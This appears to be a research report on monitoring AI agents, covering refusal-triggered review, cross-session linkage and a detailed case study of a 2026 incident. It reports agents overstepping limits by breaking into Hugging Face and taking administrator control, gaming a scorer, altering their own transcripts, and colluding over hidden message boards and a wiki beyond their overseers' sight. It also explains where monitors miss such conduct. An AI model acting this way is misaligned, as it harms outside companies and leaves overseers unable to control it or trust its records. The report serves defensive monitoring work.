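Longer windows produce more false links. With 100,000 sessions a day and a test that wrongly links one pair in a million, comparing each new session with the previous day's traffic gives about 10,000 false links a day. A 30-day window gives about 300,000 a day. Narrowing the search by subject helps, but the number of harmless matches still grows with time. If five people a day legitimately ask about individual salaries, a refusal on that subject will have five harmless matches after a day and 150 after a month.

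A review window can also shrink by accident. Azarafrooz notes that when a log no longer fits into a model's context, the natural choice is to drop the oldest messages, where slow campaigns begin. A seeker might then not have to wait for the window to pass, because heavy traffic from other people would push the first requests out of the log.

A service can keep different kinds of information for different lengths of time. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a design that decides whether to admit each agent action, counts denials over both ten minutes and 24 hours. In one test, the longer count caused it to deny a borderline request that it would otherwise have sent to a person for review. It would be safer to let old evidence trigger a review but never a refusal by itself.

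Keeping only a short record of each refusal makes long windows much cheaper. Suppose an operator has 1,000 sessions a day, each 3,000 tokens long, and 100 of them contain a refusal. The full text of one day takes 3 million tokens. If each refusal record takes 100 tokens, the same space holds 300 days of records. The operator could delete ordinary sessions after a few days and still recognise a request that it refused last spring. But it could no longer discover that two old sessions, neither of them refused, had together revealed something.

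### Reviewing only after a refusal

The records could also decide when to read anything at all, if the monitor compared sessions only to follow up a refusal. This refusal-triggered review is untested, but its cost is easy to estimate. If a share $r$ of sessions contains a refusal, and the monitor reads $k$ later sessions for each one, it reads

$$r\times k$$

times as much as a single pass through all the traffic. When one session in ten contains a refusal and the monitor follows each up in ten later sessions, it saves nothing compared with reading every session once. When one in 100 does, it reads only a tenth as much.

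For agents, it is realistic to expect a denial in one in ten tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a system that blocks actions that break a company's rules, using simulated customer-service tasks. The system denied at least one action in 68 of 600 airline trials and 131 of 1,368 retail trials. Many denials came from agents that acted before getting a confirmation or looking up required information, and about 80% of the trials with a denial still succeeded. Following up every denial would therefore mostly mean reading about agents that corrected a mistake. The rate can be much lower for a public service. Anthropic's classifier for weapons-related requests flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so a monitor could read 2,000 later exchanges for each flag before it had read as much as it would by reviewing every exchange once.

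A refusal can also cover harmless commands. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), researchers hid part of their code from a coding agent and counted 64 denials in seven weeks of ordinary work. In 54 of them, the system refused a whole chain of commands because one involved something protected. A monitor that stored the full chain as the refused request would later treat harmless commands, such as listing a directory, as attempts to get round the refusal, so it needs to record which command caused the denial.

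A long-window review system should also start only one review when an agent repeats a denied call. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of payment authorisation under attack, recorded 9,385 denied calls in 4,960 test runs, because agents often called the same tool again after a denial. Starting a review for every denied call, rather than one per run, would nearly double the number of reviews without identifying any more information-seekers.

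The closest tested design, from Zhang, Yang and Xu's *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), uses simple rules as its trigger. The rules select which actions a language model examines, for instance when an agent reads sensitive data and then sends something out. The researchers used a language model to improve both the rules and the auditor's instructions on one set of tasks, then tested them on 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs of other tasks.

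| What the language model examines | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the initial rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the improved rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

The improved version used 69% fewer tokens but missed seven more unsafe runs overall. The model caught ten runs only when it examined every action. In five of these, the rules had skipped the action that showed the run was unsafe. Two of the skipped actions were browser clicks, and the log didn't record what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the model examined the relevant actions but judged them less serious than they were. The lower false-alarm rate is less certain, since it reflects four false alarms instead of eight, and on a separate validation set the improved version flagged 24.2% of safe runs.

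Zhang and colleagues' results show that a trigger can save most of the reading and that a poorly tuned system can miss most of the harm. But they examined each run by itself, so their results don't show how well a refusal would work as a trigger across sessions. Even a perfectly tuned refusal trigger would miss someone who asked for the March and April team totals from the start, because nobody would have refused either request.

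### Measurements that would settle the cost

An operator could test whether refusal-triggered review is worthwhile by running it alongside a complete review of the same logs for a limited time. The complete review would be expensive, but it would show what the trigger missed. If that costs too much, the operator could review a random sample of tasks without refusals, reading all the sessions in each task together so that the sample doesn't separate the parts of a split request.

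The most useful measurement for choosing a window is the time between a refusal and the moment the same information arrives by another route. If nine in ten unauthorised repeats come within a day, a 30-day window adds much more reading and many false links to catch the remaining tenth. If they are spread evenly over a month, a one-day window misses nearly all of them. Operators should measure this for people who know about the window as well as for agents that don't, since only the people are likely to wait it out.

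A service should report how many harmless people it refuses or delays for each additional campaign it catches, and how many minutes of review each catch takes. It should measure both at the real ratio of harmless to harmful traffic, because a monitor that is practical at 100 to one may not be at 100,000 to one. It should also test reviewers on cases with known answers, because the estimate that a review is worth $5 at a probability of 0.05% assumed a reviewer who is always right. If a reviewer misses half of the campaigns, the probability at which a review pays for itself doubles.

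## What the July 2026 OpenAI incident shows

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these later joined the attack. Because OpenAI ran all the agents and kept their transcripts, the incident can be used to test per-session review, pooling and linkage with far better records than a public service would have.

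The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and according to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. On average, a task from that group therefore came up about 47 times as often as a task outside it.

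Agents with hopeless tasks looked for another way to pass. They soon worked out how to produce the flags, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

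### The message board's first and second versions

The agents' messages began two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the internal store from which agents install software, asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents came across such notes the next day and began to add their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given many agents the same login to the store.

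OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this several times:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
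| 4–5 July | An outage of the store after heavy agent activity, then signs that agents had taken administrator control | Took the store offline and rebuilt it, which erased the board |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of the store's credentials | Stopped the test, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

The outage was the first event that led OpenAI to close the channel, but there had been earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several of them and failed to act on others.

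OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found another way to leave messages in the rebuilt store. Three hours after the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The new instances couldn't have read the old messages, because the rebuild had erased them. But OpenAI reports that the new instances ran on a model trained while the first board was in use, and that training had rewarded unauthorised communication in rare cases. The model had probably learned to look for other agents. A monitor that searched the July sessions for text from the June ones might have found no matches, even though the earlier activity helped to cause the later activity.

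OpenAI's responders removed the shared login and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. A record of the closure that only listed those repairs wouldn't have covered the new route, but it could have helped if it had stated that agents in separate runs must not exchange information, whatever part of the store they used.

### How far this resembles a repeated request

The incident is not a clean case of a request being refused and then repeated elsewhere, because no one had refused the agents on the board a particular piece of information. OpenAI had set up the test without internet access or contact between agents, and many of the agents were working on a task that had no solution.

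Two episodes come closer. On 13 May, a day after the note about the protein database, a second agent in the same experiment needed the same file. It had internet access, and when ordinary searches failed, it tried an access token that a Hugging Face user had left exposed. The second agent was looking for what the first couldn't get, but its own task also required the file.

In the other episode, on 10 July, agents asked for access to private datasets on Hugging Face. A few received approval. Others got no reply, or wanted datasets for which they couldn't request access. The next day, agents broke in and downloaded private datasets. An unanswered request isn't a refusal, and METR doesn't trace individual requests through to the downloads, but in this episode agents did take without permission a kind of information that others had asked for.

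The incident therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents get round refusals. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists separate kinds of test for whether agents bypass explicit denials and whether they carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. An agent could do well on the first and badly on the second, and most of what happened on the message board concerns unauthorised requests from other agents.

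### What a per-session monitor could have caught

OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running on these tests, so the incident isn't an example of per-session review failing. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters report that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default.

The transcripts contained plenty of evidence for a monitor to find. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and crossed the limit it had just stated. A reviewer could have seen all of this in one session.

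Reading sessions individually would also have been fairer to the agents that declined to take part. Some read the board, decided the activity was unethical and left. A monitor that treated every visit to the board as evidence of participation would have grouped them with the attackers.

In October, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity through its new layered monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to the agents came eight days after the breach began. The replay result is the strongest point in favour of per-session review, because the system's early layers work mostly from individual transcripts.

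But the replay is better evidence about escapes than about shared information. Hugging Face's systems first disclosed internal data to an agent at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so an alert 30 hours earlier would have come at 22:38 on 9 July. Agents had been posting messages since the afternoon of 8 July. Unless the alert came well over 30 hours ahead, they would already have been exchanging findings for more than a day. If they had been sharing salaries instead of hacking techniques, the alert would have come too late.

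The replay was also retrospective, and OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' recall for the same kinds of behaviour. A good result on that incident is therefore weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform in the next one. A single detection time also doesn't show how many false alarms the system would have raised. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if 20,000 of them had behaved properly, a false-positive rate of 1% would have given the responders 200 false alarms.

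Someone would also have had to act on the alert. On 27 June, responders received a genuine alert, correctly traced it to agents using a message board, and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's current rule, responders should pause the activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. That rule might have prevented the attack if OpenAI had classed the June alert as severe.

### What the combined records could have shown

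The July outage was a signal of fleet-wide activity, since it took many agents together to bring down the store. But it came late, 53 days after the first note, and responders could tell from it only that something was overloading the store, not that agents were sharing information.

A count of unusual entries in the store might have worked sooner. METR examined the part of the store that held the main board and found about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million were pieces of messages or files. Judging by a sample of the rest, fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. Like Javed and Paxson's count of failed logins, this count would not have required knowing which agents were working together. But METR's figures come from a copy made on 20 July, so they don't show how early the abnormal entries would have stood out.

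Changes in what the agents were working on would have been another sign. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. After one of them found a way to read the company's internal files, the share rose above 90% within hours. Hundreds of agents with different tasks turning to the same outside company on the same day is much stronger evidence of coordination than a single transcript of one agent changing its plan, which is common. By then, however, the attack had begun.

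The division of labour was visible only across sessions. METR estimates that one coordinating agent, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agent runs had received work from this agent, either directly or through others. A reviewer reading only one of those nine transcripts could see an assignment arrive, but not that the same agent was directing several projects at once.

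Some agents also took risks for the benefit of others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. In several cases the volunteer's run crashed while the rest of the group learned something useful. The volunteer's final result would look like an ordinary failure, and the benefit would appear only in other agents' sessions. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. An operator that assesses each agent separately would therefore underestimate what the group can do.

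A monitor could have discovered the board from the transcript of a single agent that had found it, because those agents wrote about it openly and often with excitement. Pooling evidence would have shown how many agents were involved, who was directing them and where they were heading.

OpenAI also needed to pool what its staff knew. By 5 July, people at the company had seen the board in late May and again on 27 June, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know about it or understand what the communication meant. They treated the fault in the store as a security problem, repaired it, and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI now plans to set rules for when staff must escalate unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs.

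### Failed linkage inside one company

The agents were hard to tell apart, even though OpenAI owned all of them. While they shared one login, the login name in the store's records didn't identify which agent had written a note. Removing the shared login in July didn't solve this, because agents could post to the new board without logging in, and they signed their messages with names they had made up.

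METR could still match most messages to their authors by searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. But this took an investigation, and METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions because the transcripts didn't include them. If OpenAI had given each agent an identity and made the store record it, a monitor could have looked up who wrote a message immediately.

That would have covered only the store. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's identifiers would have been meaningless. These channels seem to have carried a small minority of the traffic, but even a little traffic is enough to pass on a password.

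On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different internal model, found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator control. The two groups did not share a task, a model or a conversation, so a monitor that linked sessions by any of those would have missed the connection. Tracking the key material could have caught it.

A protected item also linked the two companies' investigations. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's store in its own investigation. Until then, neither company knew that its evidence and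 the other's came from the same attack.

### Altered transcripts and other limits

All of this depends on the transcripts being accurate, and some weren't. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the recorded action or result differed from the real one. The alterations it found were small, obvious tests. Its search missed some cases, so the true share is probably higher, and METR can't rule out subtler changes.

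OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use, but METR found alterations in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. These statements can both be true only if the monitors use a different record from the one METR received. Operators have reason to check which record their own monitors use before relying on per-session review, because a monitor can't flag an action that is missing from its record.

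The alterations wouldn't necessarily have defeated a monitor. The preparations for them remained visible in the transcripts, and the agents showed little interest in changing their written reasoning. They were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The network logs that OpenAI's layer 3 consults could also expose an altered transcript, even when only one session is under suspicion.

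Nearly all the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later, and the period it studied ended on 13 July, so OpenAI is the main source for the events of May and June and for the later attack on its own systems. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would have worked, so its findings neither confirm nor contradict the replay. Most of METR's transcripts came from agents that had used the board, so they show in detail how those agents behaved, but not how often an agent that hadn't used it would have looked suspicious.

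The agents weren't typical either. About 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and did not intend to release. They also ran without the safeguards that customers get. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, using the company's production instructions and software reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The incident shows what agents can do when they have the opportunity, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how often customers' agents attack infrastructure.

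### The wiki case

In September 2026, researchers reported on the website collusion.wiki that they had found about 18,000 posts, mostly on a little-used German wiki, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers believe these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

The agents had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by looking things up online. They had plenty of time for the first question, but sometimes only about a minute for each later one. OpenAI had apparently allowed them to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to post to the wiki anyway, and from 16 June they used it to exchange answers and find out which questions came next. Many agents had the same questions, so those further along could tell others what to prepare for.

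This is closer to a refused request than the Hugging Face attack was. The task withheld the next question from each agent until the right moment, and another session supplied it early. The agent that posted the question broke a rule, but the one that read it only opened a public web page, which its task allowed. A per-session monitor would have been more likely to catch the first agent than the second.

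The wiki's owner could have noticed the activity without any of OpenAI's records, because the site had received 20 edits in the previous decade and agents made about 13,000 in one week. An administrator did notice and began deleting pages. It was harder to work out who was responsible. The researchers point out that 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses, and that OpenAI's page-reading tool usually visited the same pages within minutes. They counted more than 3,700 names, but the agents chose their own names, so the number of agents could be quite different. The researchers could see only the public posts. They couldn't see the agents' reasoning, which would have been the best evidence of whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules.

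Computers at addresses registered to OpenAI began visiting the wiki on 21 June, and the agents almost stopped posting the next day. The researchers infer that staff had found the posts and intervened. If so, OpenAI shut down one unauthorised channel between its agents. Five days later, responders to the 27 June alert found agents using another and let the test continue.
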